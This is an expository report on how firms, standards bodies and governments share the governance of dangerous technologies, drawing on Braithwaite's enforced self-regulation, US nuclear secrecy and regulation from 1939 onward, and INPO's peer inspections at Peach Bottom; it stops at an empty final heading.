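# How firms, standards bodies and governments share the governance of dangerous technologies

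## What do firms, standards bodies and governments each do about a dangerous technology?

The governance of a dangerous technology consists of the rules, inspections, penalties and payments that keep its hazards within limits. Governments do only part of this work. Engineers in private firms often know the hazard best, committees of experts write many of the detailed rules, and commercial laboratories do much of the testing. The nuclear industry, pathogen laboratories and DNA synthesis companies each divide this work differently. How to divide it is now a pressing question because a few firms are building frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose AI models, while governments and standards bodies are still working out the rules.

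In this report, a technology is dangerous when much of its harm falls on third parties who neither make nor buy it, such as the town downwind of a reactor or the family that catches a virus from a laboratory technician. These people have no contract with the maker and no price to bargain over. By contrast, a ladder can injure its buyer, but the buyer can inspect it first, pay more for a sturdier one, or go to another shop, so the maker has a commercial reason to take care.

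Economists call a cost that falls on third parties an externality. If a firm spends *x* on safety, an accident happens with probability *p(x)*, which falls as *x* rises. An accident costs the firm *F* and third parties *T*. The firm's own expected cost, including safety spending, is *x + p(x)F*, while the expected cost to everyone is *x + p(x)(F + T)*. A firm that minimises only its own cost therefore spends too little on safety, and the shortfall grows as *T* rises relative to *F*. Courts can narrow the gap by making the firm pay *T*, but only where victims can prove the cause and the firm has the money. A large enough accident will cost more than everything the firm owns.

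Managers take more care than the formula predicts, up to a point. In *Enforced Self-Regulation*, Braithwaite (1982) drew on interviews with more than 200 senior executives in fifty transnational companies. One drug company had scrapped a batch that was slightly too strong because its quality director wanted staff to take specifications seriously, even though government inspectors would probably never have noticed. Braithwaite concluded that a voluntary programme will stop violations that cost the company money, many that cost it nothing, and even some that are profitable in the short run. He expected management to commonly ignore recommendations that would cost more than that.

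### Six functions, and a kettle

Governing a hazard requires six tasks: setting the acceptable level of risk, writing technical rules, checking compliance, punishing breaches, sharing information on incidents, and paying for harm. Electric kettles require all six, because a kettle fire can burn down the flat next door.

A legislature sets the acceptable risk, often only by requiring that household goods be safe in ordinary use. That doesn't tell the designer of an electric kettle how thick to make the insulation, so a standards body, which writes agreed technical rules through committees of firms, experts and officials, fills in the detail. Its technical standard sets maximum surface temperatures and specifies how the cut-out switch must behave when the kettle boils dry. The manufacturer sends samples to a private laboratory, which tests them against the standard and issues a certificate.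 If the kettles on sale don't match the samples, a public authority can fine the maker or order a recall, though a large retailer may drop the product sooner. Shops, fire brigades and the maker's complaints desk pass on reports of scorched worktops, and the committee can tighten the next edition of the standard. If a kettle causes a kitchen fire, the maker or its insurer pays for the damage, sometimes after a court case.

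The first two functions are hard to separate. How many kitchen fires a country should tolerate is a question of values, and the melting point of a plastic is a question of fact, but a committee that picks a test temperature is partly answering both. The kettle is also an easy case. Its failures are small, frequent and easy to trace, so the committee has plenty to learn from and the maker can afford the damages. A reactor or a high-containment laboratory has very few accidents, and a single one may cost more than any firm could pay, so the last two functions are weaker where an accident would do the most harm.

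### What each actor brings, and what it lacks

Firms know their own processes, can stop them immediately, and can send inspectors where public officials cannot go. Braithwaite compared company and government inspections at one Australian subsidiary of an American drug company. Headquarters sent three inspectors twice a year, unannounced, for more than a week at a time. The government health department sent one inspector for one day a year, on a date the staff knew. That is at least thirty inspector-days a year from headquarters and one from the government. Company inspectors could also set traps. A quality manager suspected that his laboratory was recording weak samples as full strength, so he slipped understrength product into the queue to see whether anyone would report it. No government inspector had the legal power to do this.

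The comparison covers effort, not results, and by Braithwaite's own account the companies with serious compliance groups were among the more reputable in the industry. It still shows that firms can often police themselves better than the state can. But they lack a reliable reason to do so when the cost is high and the benefit goes to strangers.

Standards bodies bring procedure and shared expertise. Competitors who would never show one another their designs will agree on a test method in committee, and the result carries some authority because no single firm wrote it. *Exploring the formal and informal roles of regulatory intermediaries* (Brès, Mena and Salles-Djelic, 2019) describes the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) as a private body whose authority to set standards is widely accepted. In most countries, auditors must be accredited before they can certify anyone against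 ISO standards. But a standards body cannot compel anyone to follow its rules, which bind only when a law, a contract or a funder requires them, as when American states wrote the engineers' boiler code into their statutes.

A standards committee is not necessarily neutral. *Political Contestation in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (Meyer 2012) describes one at the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) that set out to design a common freight container for road, rail and water. Firms that combined rail and road transport had the strongest interest in the work and did most of it. In May 1997 the committee reached a preliminary agreement on two containers, both wider than shipping operators would have liked. Meyer still judged the design a great improvement for every mode of transport. The bias is relevant to safety rules because the people whom a dangerous technology might harm can seldom spare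 an engineer for a few years of meetings.

Governments bring legal force and a public mandate. Only the state can close a plant against its owner's will, and only a legislature can claim to decide on behalf of the people living nearby how much risk they should bear. But governments have limited knowledge and too few staff. Braithwaite thought public inspection programmes in safety, pollution and product design were uniformly abysmal, and doubted that any realistic budget would make them adequate. An industry body working under a statute could inspect a far larger share of firms. The National Association of Securities Dealers inspected 45 per cent of its members in 1968, whereas the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator, inspected 5.5 per cent of the dealers outside the association in 1969.

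### The regulator–intermediary–target model

Textbook accounts of regulation have two parties, one that makes rules and one that obeys them. The testing laboratory in the kettle example is neither. Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal (2017), in *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries*, put such go-betweens at the centre of a three-party model:

R (regulator) → I (intermediary) → T (target)

The regulator adopts a rule to change the target's behaviour, and the intermediary helps it do so, either under a formal contract or informally. The intermediary may interpret the rule, give advice, monitor, certify, or settle disputes. Regulators turn to intermediaries for capacities they lack, which Abbott and colleagues group under four headings: the ability to carry out work in the field, expertise, independence, and legitimacy in the eyes of those affected. The United States Food and Drug Administration, for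 instance, has too few inspectors for imported food, so it enlists two levels of intermediaries, with independent bodies accrediting the private auditors who inspect suppliers.

The letters stand for roles, not kinds of organisation. The Marine Stewardship Council, a private body that writes rules for sustainable fishing, is a regulator even though no fishery has to join. A standards body acts as a regulator when firms adopt its standard voluntarily, and more like an intermediary when it translates a statute's broad wording into test methods. If it does enough of this translation, it may become a second regulator in practice.

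Auditors also influence the rules, because they learn which ones are ambiguous or impossible to check, and regulators listen to them. Brès and colleagues argue that this informal influence may matter more than the auditors' official job of monitoring. They cite the Marine Stewardship Council's auditors, whose experience certifying fisheries gave them a say in later revisions. Such feedback can improve a rule, but it can also distort it, since inspection firms prefer requirements they can verify from documents in an office, which is cheaper than inspecting in person.

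Regulatory capture, the bending of a rule-maker, regulator or auditor towards the interests of those it is meant to constrain, can therefore happen in several ways. In the classic case, the target of the rules dominates the regulator. Where an intermediary such as an auditor is involved, the target may win over the auditor instead, most easily when it pays the auditor's fee and can take its business elsewhere. The intermediary may also steer the regulator towards rules that create demand for its own services. Abbott and colleagues add that the regulator may dominate the intermediary and destroy the independence that made it useful, or set it up mainly to appear to be acting. A third party can also make capture harder, because a firm may then have to win over two organisations that are watching each other. Much depends on who appoints the intermediary and how, which *Enriching the RIT framework*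 (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) presents as a general lesson for policy.

The model fits the middle functions best. It focuses on what happens after a regulator has adopted a rule, so it covers checking and punishing well but is less useful on how much risk to accept or who pays afterwards.

### From self-governance to direct regulation

Arrangements differ in who performs each function, and they can be ordered by how much the state does. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) presents such a scale as a pyramid, with self-regulation as the broad base, enforced self-regulation above it, and command regulation at the top, first with discretion over punishment and then without it. The table below calls the base "self-governance" and the top "direct regulation". It also adds co-regulation, in which law sets the aims and private bodies write or apply the detailed rules under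 state supervision. The entries describe typical cases.

| Function | Self-governance | Co-regulation | Enforced self-regulation | Direct regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting acceptable risk | Firms, by agreement | Legislature, as broad aims | Legislature, as minimum standards | Legislature or agency |
| Writing technical rules | Firms or their association | Standards body or industry body | Each firm for itself; agency ratifies | Agency |
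| Checking compliance | Firms themselves or one another | Private certifier or industry body, under state supervision | Firm's own compliance group; agency audits the group | State inspectors |
| Punishing breaches | Expulsion, lost business | Loss of certificate, then the state | Firm disciplines staff; state punishes the firm | State |
| Sharing incident information | Firms, if they choose | Firms to certifier and agency | Compliance director to agency | Firms to agency, by law |
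| Paying for harm | Firm or insurer, through the courts | The same | The same | The same, sometimes with public money |

The bottom row hardly changes from left to right. Even where firms agree on limits among themselves, with little involvement from government or standards bodies, the state still has a role through its courts.

Under enforced self-regulation, as Braithwaite originally proposed it, government would compel each company to write rules for its own circumstances. Citizens' groups would have a chance to comment, and an agency would then approve the rules or send them back as too weak. The company would pay for its own independent compliance group, and public inspectors would test whether that group was tough enough. If managers overruled the group, its director would have to tell the agency or face criminal liability. Breaking the approved rules would be an offence like any other.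 Firms too small to afford a compliance group would stay under ordinary inspection. The legislature would still decide how much risk to allow. For example, it might instruct the mine safety agency to approve rules that would halve coal-mining deaths and injuries by a given year.

One argument for tailored rules uses a result that Braithwaite took from the economists Viscusi and Zeckhauser. A firm that looks only at cost will comply with a standard when compliance costs less than the expected penalty (the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection). Tightening the standard makes compliance much more expensive but barely changes the expected penalty. Firms that still comply perform better, but others stop complying and risk the penalty, and past some point the industry's overall performance gets worse. A firm with an old plant will stop complying at a looser standard than a firm about to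 build one, so an agency that can demand more of the second firm may protect the public better than an agency with a single rule for both. Braithwaite described the scheme as "impractical" when he proposed it, and could find only partial versions, in aviation, mining and pharmaceuticals.

Whether enforced self-regulation belongs above co-regulation on the scale is debatable. The firm writes its own rules, which suggests less government involvement. But an agency has to approve each firm's rules individually, which involves it more closely than recognising one standard for an entire industry.

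### The shadow of hierarchy

Ayres and Braithwaite recommended that a government start at the base of the scale and make plain that it is willing to climb. A second pyramid, for individual firms, rises from persuasion through warning letters, civil fines and prosecution to the loss of a licence. They argued that a regulator that can only revoke licences is weak, because everyone knows it will not shut down a television station over a minor offence, whereas one with graded penalties has a credible next step. As evidence, they cited a classification of 96 Australian agencies that identified a cluster of "benign big guns", which had enormous powers but almost never used them. The data could not show whether those agencies achieved their goals, so the finding is consistent with the theory but does not really test it.

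Political scientists call the wider idea the shadow of hierarchy, meaning the credible prospect that the state will impose rules if private actors do not make their own. "Hierarchy" here means decisions by legislatures and executives. *Introduction. The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance* (Héritier and Lehmkuhl, 2008) examines whether newer, softer forms of governance can solve problems without it. The logic is again a comparison of costs. Suppose restraint that firms design themselves would cost them *c*, the state's rules would cost them *C*, and they put the chance of legislation at *q* if they do nothing. They then have reason to act when *c* is less than *qC*. An idle threat therefore achieves little. Firms will also offer only about as much restraint as it takes to make legislation unlikely, which may be much less than third parties need. And since every firm escapes the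 law if the others behave, each is tempted to leave the effort to them. Ayres and Braithwaite saw a role here for trade associations, which can discipline members that free-ride.

Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, studied voluntary environmental agreements by European industry and found that the threat of legislation made firms willing to regulate themselves.

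Meyer's freight container case does not fit the usual theory that a credible threat of legislation speeds private agreement. In 2003 the European Commission proposed to recognise the committee's designs as official European standards. Use was to remain voluntary, but the Commission indicated that coercive legislation might follow if the industry did not settle on a single standard. It declined to explain what it had in mind, and rumours spread of tax incentives, conditions on public funding, and an eventual ban on other containers. The industry believed the threat, and the private process began to fail almost at once. Meyer argues that the threat opened the committee's work to political dispute and worsened the difficulty private rule-makers already have in reaching decisions.

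This is only one case, and it concerns compatibility, not safety. Six years had also passed since the preliminary agreement, so the process may have been less healthy in 2003 than Meyer suggests. Still, the case bears on Ayres and Braithwaite's confident claim that uncertainty about the state's next move helps the regulator, because firms cannot work out the odds and a bluff may succeed. The container firms could not work out the odds either. Plausibly, they had little reason to fight a voluntary standard, but the prospect of compulsion gave every operator whose containers did not fit the standard a reason to fight it.

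## How did control of nuclear research pass from scientists to the state?

In 1939 the only people trying to restrict nuclear research were a few of the physicists doing it. They faced no threat of legislation, and most officials had barely heard of uranium fission. In 1946 American law gave a federal commission control of the fuel, the reactors and much of the knowledge.

In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found in Berlin that a neutron, an uncharged particle found in atomic nuclei, can split a uranium nucleus in two. If each split, called a fission, releases more than one new neutron, those neutrons can split further nuclei in a self-sustaining chain reaction. Such a reaction could run a power station if controlled, or might make a bomb if uncontrolled.

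### Szilard's campaign of 1939

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist, had worried about chain reactions since 1933, before anyone knew of an element that would sustain one. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), reconstructed his campaign for secrecy from private papers and interviews. Szilard first took out a patent and persuaded the British government to keep it secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists suspected he was after money. They also thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind at the time.

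On 2 February 1939, Leo Szilard wrote from New York to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, the foremost nuclear physicist in France. He said it might become necessary to stop publishing, and that he would send a cable if it did. Two days later Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, wrote to Joliot-Curie about his own fission work and did not mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March the French group published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

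Fermi and Szilard had found the same thing at Columbia. Fermi considered publication basic to scientific morality, but he went along with the majority and asked the *Physical Review* to hold the Columbia papers. At the end of March, Szilard and his friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a full plan to Paris. Authors would still send papers to journals to establish who had made a discovery first, but editors would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support. Niels Bohr went along, though he doubted that secrecy could work, and a rival group in Washington agreed to hold back its future papers.

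Joliot-Curie refused to withhold his group's results. He believed in open science on principle, and his group thought it very unlikely that every laboratory would keep such a pact. It was unprecedented, and its only visible promoters were two refugees with loose ties to Columbia. The French might also lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power if others published first. American press reports had persuaded them that the news was already out. On 22 April *Nature* printed their estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5), and physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

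Weart's judgement that the campaign had come "within an inch of success" seems generous. If ten laboratories each had a 90 per cent chance of keeping quiet and decided independently, the chance that all ten would do so would be only about 35 per cent. In fact, each laboratory had less reason to wait once it expected another to publish, and Columbia released its papers soon after the French refusal.

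### The Breit committee of 1940

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but American journals did not. In October President Roosevelt set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium, and Szilard hoped it would take charge of secrecy. He suggested a fund to compensate young physicists, for whom withholding a paper was a real sacrifice. The only response came in April 1940, when an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the scientists censor themselves as they felt necessary.

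Szilard had already withheld a paper of his own on reactor design when Fermi and a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons and found that it absorbs very few. A reactor running on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which was very scarce. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the measurement secret, but he agreed after George Pegram, the senior Columbia physicist who had judged secrecy hopeless a year earlier, also asked him.

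Persuading authors one at a time did not keep all sensitive work out of print. In late May Louis Turner of Princeton agreed to delay a paper predicting that uranium in a reactor would turn into a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. Turner had not realised that this was the easiest route to a bomb. But the *Physical Review* of 15 June carried a letter from two Berkeley physicists who had observed the first step of the same process without seeing its connection with fission.

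Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, a member of a division of the National Research Council, proposed that the council, an arm of the National Academy of Sciences, review sensitive papers before publication. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), the official account of the bomb project, dates the proposal to April 1940, whereas Weart puts it around the beginning of June. An editor with doubts about a uranium paper sent a copy to Breit, directly or through the chairman of the parent committee. Breit usually circulated it to the other five members of his subcommittee and then told the editor whether to print it. Papers judged sensitive went only to a limited number of researchers, and Breit offered their authors eventual publication with the original date and an acknowledgement of their public spirit. The parent committee covered every field of military interest, and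 within a year 237 journals were cooperating with it, according to the National Academies' *The Academy in World War II*.

The second attempt held largely because it no longer needed every laboratory to agree. A single laboratory could break the 1939 pact, but in 1940 a physicist who disliked the policy still had to get past an editor, and nearly all important American physics papers went through John Tate of the *Physical Review*. The field was also small enough for Breit's circle to deal with the leading laboratories by letter. The war had also changed physicists' minds. Ernest Lawrence, who led the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier. Because of the war, the committee had to control only American journals, since Britain and Germany were already silent and France was collapsing.

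Loke's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* compares six attempts by private actors to limit a technology's risks, and rates the nuclear scientists' effort and the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA as the most successful. Both involved a visible threat and a small field, and both had the cooperation of journals and the backing of eminent scientists. Loke warns that the sample is too small and too weighted towards biotechnology to show how much each factor matters.

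Loke also finds no shadow of hierarchy in the physicists' case, and nobody in Washington was threatening to legislate. But Weart goes too far in describing the procedure as free of government participation, because the government's uranium committee was already influencing who learned what. Its chairman, Lyman Briggs, who also ran the federal Bureau of Standards, sat on Breit's subcommittee. According to the National Academies, once publication had almost ceased, only Briggs's committee enabled American nuclear scientists to exchange information.

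### Did the secrecy work?

The largest claim made for the physicists' secrecy is Weart's argument that the course of the war might conceivably have changed if Fermi's figure for neutron absorption in graphite had been published. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg measured a much higher absorption than Fermi had. The German programme gave up on graphite and turned to heavy water, of which it never had enough.

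Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, dispute the idea that a faulty experiment misled the Germans. Experimenters on both sides measured the diffusion length *L*, which reflects how far neutrons travel through graphite before an atom absorbs them, and calculated absorption from it:

σₐ = 1 / (3N²σₛL²)

Here σₐ is the chance of absorption, expressed as an area, *N* is the number of atoms per unit volume, and σₛ is the corresponding area for scattering, in which a neutron bounces off. Both sides used a value of σₛ that was nearly a fifth too low, which made their absorption figures about a fifth too high. Bothe measured 9.2 millibarns for his Siemens graphite (a millibarn is 10⁻²⁷ square centimetres). With modern values this falls to 7.7, compared with 4.1 for the purest American wartime graphite and about 3.2 for pure carbon.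 The German graphite really was worse, because it contained more boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly.

German scientists discovered the boron within months. When the Army reviewed the programme in February 1942, it knew that the sample was impure but considered purer carbon practically impossible to produce. The purest graphite came from petroleum coke, and Germany's imports of American petroleum coke had stopped in January 1940. Steelmakers were desperately short of coke of any kind. The Americans succeeded mainly because they found an unusually clean coke in Pennsylvania.

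Park and colleagues make a strong case that weakens Weart's. Fermi and Anderson made their measurement in April 1940, after the coke imports had stopped, so publishing it would not have supplied better coke. But Bothe might have learned from it at once that his sample was contaminated, a year before the Army's review. We can only guess whether German industry would then have looked for cleaner material. Weart's claim also covers Soviet and British scientists, who neglected carbon too, and the evidence about German coke does not settle what they would have done.

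The secrecy came too late to hide the basic idea from the Soviet Union. Scientists had published almost a hundred articles on fission by the autumn of 1939. In February 1941, the *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* used research papers, most of them foreign, to argue that a chain reaction was possible.

The lack of new publications was also a clue that nuclear research was continuing in secret. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a physicist serving in the Red Army, looked through recent foreign journals and noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared, according to Scientific Russia's short biographical article *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one. Ordinary readers could find the same clue in Time, whose *Science Hush-Hushed* (1942)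 reported that exploration of the atom had come to a stop. Time also reported the academy's own announcement of "voluntary censorship".

Flerov's letter may have mattered less than spying. In *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, says a British report on the feasibility of a bomb reached Moscow through an agent in October 1941. The security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, suspected a trap, and nothing happened. Stalin ordered a project in September 1942, after he had received separate information about German work. Breit's committee could stop an article from being published but could not stop a spy, because only the state could vet staff, guard laboratories and prosecute leaks.

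### Contracts and contractors

By then the American government was taking control through its spending. In June 1940 Roosevelt placed the uranium committee under the new National Defense Research Committee, which gave Columbia a $40,000 contract that November. A year later the government had approved sixteen projects worth about $300,000. Smyth notes that Breit's committee soon received almost no papers, because most physicists had gone into war work.

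The state could get firms to produce the pure graphite that scientists had failed to obtain on their own. In early 1941 Szilard pressed National Carbon, the largest American producer, for graphite free of boron. The company replied that it did not consider research on that scale desirable. In 1942 Norman Hilberry, a physicist on the project, offered the company's president the highest priority in the war production system. Within a week the War Production Board had commandeered the firm's capacity. Company scientists raised the furnace temperature from 2,400°C to about 3,000°C, and the factory washed its workers' clothes in boron-free soap. On 2 December 1942 Fermi added the last shipment to his pile in Chicago and achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction.

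The Army's Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, used the same division of work on an industrial scale. The government paid for and owned the plants, while private companies designed and ran them. DuPont built and operated the plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman ran uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The companies had engineering knowledge that the Army and the physicists lacked, but they gained no right to enter the nuclear business themselves.

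### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

The end of the war reopened the question of who should control nuclear research. Even the Army wanted to relax some wartime secrecy, and a 1946 statement quoted by APS News (2024) expressed its wish to make useful information available where national security allowed. But many scientists, including Szilard, feared military control of research and lobbied against a bill that the War Department favoured. Congress instead passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), with five civilian members appointed by the President and confirmed by the Senate.

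The Act gave the commission ownership of all fissionable material, meaning the plutonium and enriched uranium that can sustain a chain reaction, and of nearly all the plants that produced it. A private company could not own a reactor but could run one for the commission under contract, as General Electric did at Hanford after taking over from DuPont in 1946.

The Act also created restricted data, a category that covered all information on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power. Such information was secret from the moment anyone produced it until the commission released it, which is why lawyers call it "born secret". Loke treats this rule as the formal version of what the physicists had begun, but it was much stricter. Breit's reviewers had considered whether a particular paper would do harm and let many through, whereas the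 Act made a whole field secret by default and punished violations with prison or, in the gravest cases, death.

Even with the law behind it, the state could not keep every nuclear secret. In 1979 the government went to court to stop a magazine from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb by Howard Morland. Morland had neither a security clearance nor access to restricted data, according to *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* in Physics Today. The government eventually dropped the case, and its attempt to suppress the article may have confirmed that he was right.

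### The 1954 Act and the split of 1974

State ownership became awkward once the federal government wanted nuclear electricity, because private utilities generated most American power. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies build and own reactors under an AEC licence and gave them access to the restricted data they needed. The government still owned the fuel and leased it to operators until Congress permitted private ownership in 1964.

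The new law required the AEC both to encourage companies to build reactors and to protect the public from those reactors. Strict licence conditions would raise costs and might drive away the investors the commissioners were trying to attract. Congress had made the industry's growth one of the AEC's official goals, so the agency had a reason to favour the industry even without regulatory capture.

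In 1956 a group of companies led by Detroit Edison applied to build an experimental fast breeder, a reactor that produces more fissionable material than it consumes, on Lake Erie between Detroit and Toledo. The Atomic Energy Commission's own safety advisers reported that they did not know enough to be confident the reactor would be safe there. The commission issued a construction permit anyway and at first withheld the advisers' report from the public. Congress then required the advisers' reports to be public and, in 1957, limited what a reactor owner would have to pay after an accident, because private insurers would not cover the full risk. Trade unions sued over the permit, but in 1961 the Supreme Court accepted the commission's argument that it could leave the final safety finding until the operating licence. Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, without serious consequences outside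 the plant.

A second dispute did more damage to the AEC's standing. By the early 1970s utilities were ordering much larger reactors, whose safety depended on emergency systems to flood the core with water if the normal cooling failed. Small-scale tests in Idaho suggested that the water might not reach the core. At long public hearings in 1972 and 1973, several of the AEC's own experts criticised its rules for these systems. The AEC division that developed reactors also controlled much of the safety research, and its head gave priority to the breeder reactor.

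Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. Licensing and safety went to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975, while research, promotion and weapons went to a separate agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. The split was only partly about safety. After the oil embargo of 1973, the government also wanted one agency to develop every source of energy, and that agency could hardly license reactors as well.

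The split freed the regulator from the duty to promote nuclear power, but most of the AEC's regulatory staff and rules moved to the NRC. The utilities still owned the reactors and knew the most about running them from day to day. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, they began to inspect one another as well.

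## When do competing firms police one another?

In March 1979 part of the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. Little radiation escaped, but the accident also hurt companies that had run their own reactors well. The public reaction kept the industry from expanding for more than three decades, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied the nuclear industry in 2011 as a possible model for oil companies. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island recommended that a new regulatory agency prescribe strict standards, but also told the industry to set and police its own. Two months later, in December 1979, the utilities founded the non-profit Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

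In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's book about the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), utility officials recall that before the Three Mile Island accident each company had behaved like an "island unto itself". The title describes the companies' position after the accident, when any one of them could ruin the rest.

After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in December 1984, chemical companies created Responsible Care, a programme of voluntary codes that began in Canada in 1985 and reached the United States in 1989. The main studies of the programme found no sign that its members cut pollution faster than other firms. By contrast, the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) helped remove the leadership of a large utility.

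### How INPO inspects a plant

In 2011 INPO was inspecting each nuclear site every two years, with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were peers borrowed from other companies for that one inspection. The team studied the plant's data for two weeks, spent two more on site, and took another week or two to write up and review its findings. It watched crews handle simulated emergencies and, where possible, real start-ups and shutdowns. INPO avoided checklists because it did not want plants to concentrate on ticking boxes.

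INPO grades each site from 1, the best, to 5. At an annual conference, its president gathered the chief executives, then 26 of them, in a private room and read out every site's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At the dinner for all the guests, INPO named only the plants with a 1, an honour that a former chief nuclear officer compared to an Academy Award. About 40 per cent of sites got a 1, and 10 to 15 per cent got a 3 or a 4.

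Poor grades also cost utilities money. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer, covers utilities for damage to their own plants and for interruptions in power. It can see the grades and charges well-graded sites less. A utility that left INPO would have to show NEIL how it would replace INPO's oversight, and the National Commission expected NEIL to quickly consider withdrawing its cover, though no utility had tried to leave.

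The NRC can close a plant, which INPO cannot. The two organisations meet four times a year, and INPO tells the NRC when it finds serious problems at a plant. The NRC also relies on INPO to accredit the utilities' training programmes. In *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), Place, an INPO executive vice president, says that accreditation is the only part of INPO's work directly tied to NRC regulation. A panel of five, at least three of them from outside the nuclear utilities, decides every six years whether to renew each accreditation.

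### Shared liability under the Price-Anderson Act

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 can make utilities pay for one another's accidents. It limits what a reactor owner must pay after an accident and requires owners to buy the maximum available private insurance. If a major accident costs more than this insurance covers, the blogger Aashish Reddy explains, every licensee in the country owes a further payment, called a retrospective premium.

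Suppose, with invented round figures, that there are 100 reactors, each with $500 million of private insurance and a retrospective premium of up to $150 million. An accident at one of them causes third parties $5.5 billion of harm. Insurers pay the first $500 million, and the reactors' owners split the remaining $5 billion at $50 million per reactor. A company with four sound reactors therefore pays $200 million for an accident at another company's plant. The scheme can pay at most $15.5 billion, and Congress would have to decide who bears any harm above that.

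The owner of the failed reactor pays the same $50 million as each of the other owners, only 1 per cent of the shared bill. The Act therefore weakens a careless owner's financial reason to protect outsiders, but gives the other owners a reason to watch that owner.

If the weak plant has a 1-in-1,000 chance of such an accident each year, and regular inspection would halve that chance, inspection saves the four-reactor company an expected $100,000 a year and the whole industry $2.5 million. No company would send a team of 20 to a rival's plant to save $100,000, but the companies might pay for a team together. INPO's 2010 budget was $99 million, or about $1.5 million for each of the 66 sites it covered. On these figures, shared liability would justify inspecting the weak plant but not a plant ten times safer. The utilities worried more about losing public consent to run reactors at all.

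### Peach Bottom

INPO had little success at first at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by Philadelphia Electric. INPO's president, Zack Pate, recounted the history in a letter to the company's board. Austin (1988), the company's president, forwarded the letter to the NRC. In December 1984 INPO's inspectors told the company's two most senior executives that the plant's performance was declining and that supervisors would not confront poor work. A year later they rated the plant 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low", and found management defensive at the meeting that followed. In late 1986 the plant improved slightly and received a 4. The NRC's chairman also met the chief executive privately that November to express concern.

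In late 1986 the Philadelphia Electric Company hired six General Electric engineers to make its reactor operators more professional. The operators resented them. When complaints to management achieved nothing, the engineers told the NRC that operators were sleeping on shift. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered both reactors to shut because, according to its *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988), it no longer had reasonable assurance that the company would run the plant safely. Witnesses later described video games and paper-ball fights in the control room, and one occasion when everybody in it was asleep.

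The National Commission credits INPO's concerns with prompting the Peach Bottom shutdown. Pate, who had good reason to claim the credit, attributed the shutdown to the reports of sleeping operators. The commission states that a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown, but Peach Bottom ran for more than a year after first receiving that grade.

INPO had more influence once the plant was closed. At the chief executive's request, it formed a five-person industry panel to advise on the recovery. The company then sent the NRC a recovery plan without giving the panel a proper chance to review it. In August 1987 Pate briefed a special committee of the board and warned that the company's approach to running reactors had not fundamentally changed. In September INPO's inspectors found many of the same problems and rated the plant 5 again. When they presented the results of that autumn's visits, the chief executive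 asked, in effect, why they were telling him about problems when he had just reorganised.

On 11 January 1988 Pate wrote to the chairman of the board committee. He called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and blamed corporate management for it. He sent copies for every director and asked the company to share the letter with NEIL, with the utilities that co-owned the plant, and with the heads of the NRC. Austin resigned on 3 February, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (2019). The NRC's *Philadelphia Electric Company (PECO) Nuclear Management Update* (1988) records that on 7 March the company announced that its chairman and chief executive, James Everett, would retire. In August the NRC imposed a $1.25 million fine, the largest in its history. The co-owners were liable for part of it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation*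 (1988).

Both executives kept their jobs through three years of private criticism. Their departures became public within two months of a letter addressed to the directors and also meant for the insurer, the co-owners and the regulator. By then the plant had been closed for most of a year, so the letter cannot fully explain the departures. But the case suggests that INPO's judgement had the most influence when it reached people who could dismiss the management, charge it more or keep the plant shut.

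### Did INPO make reactors safer?

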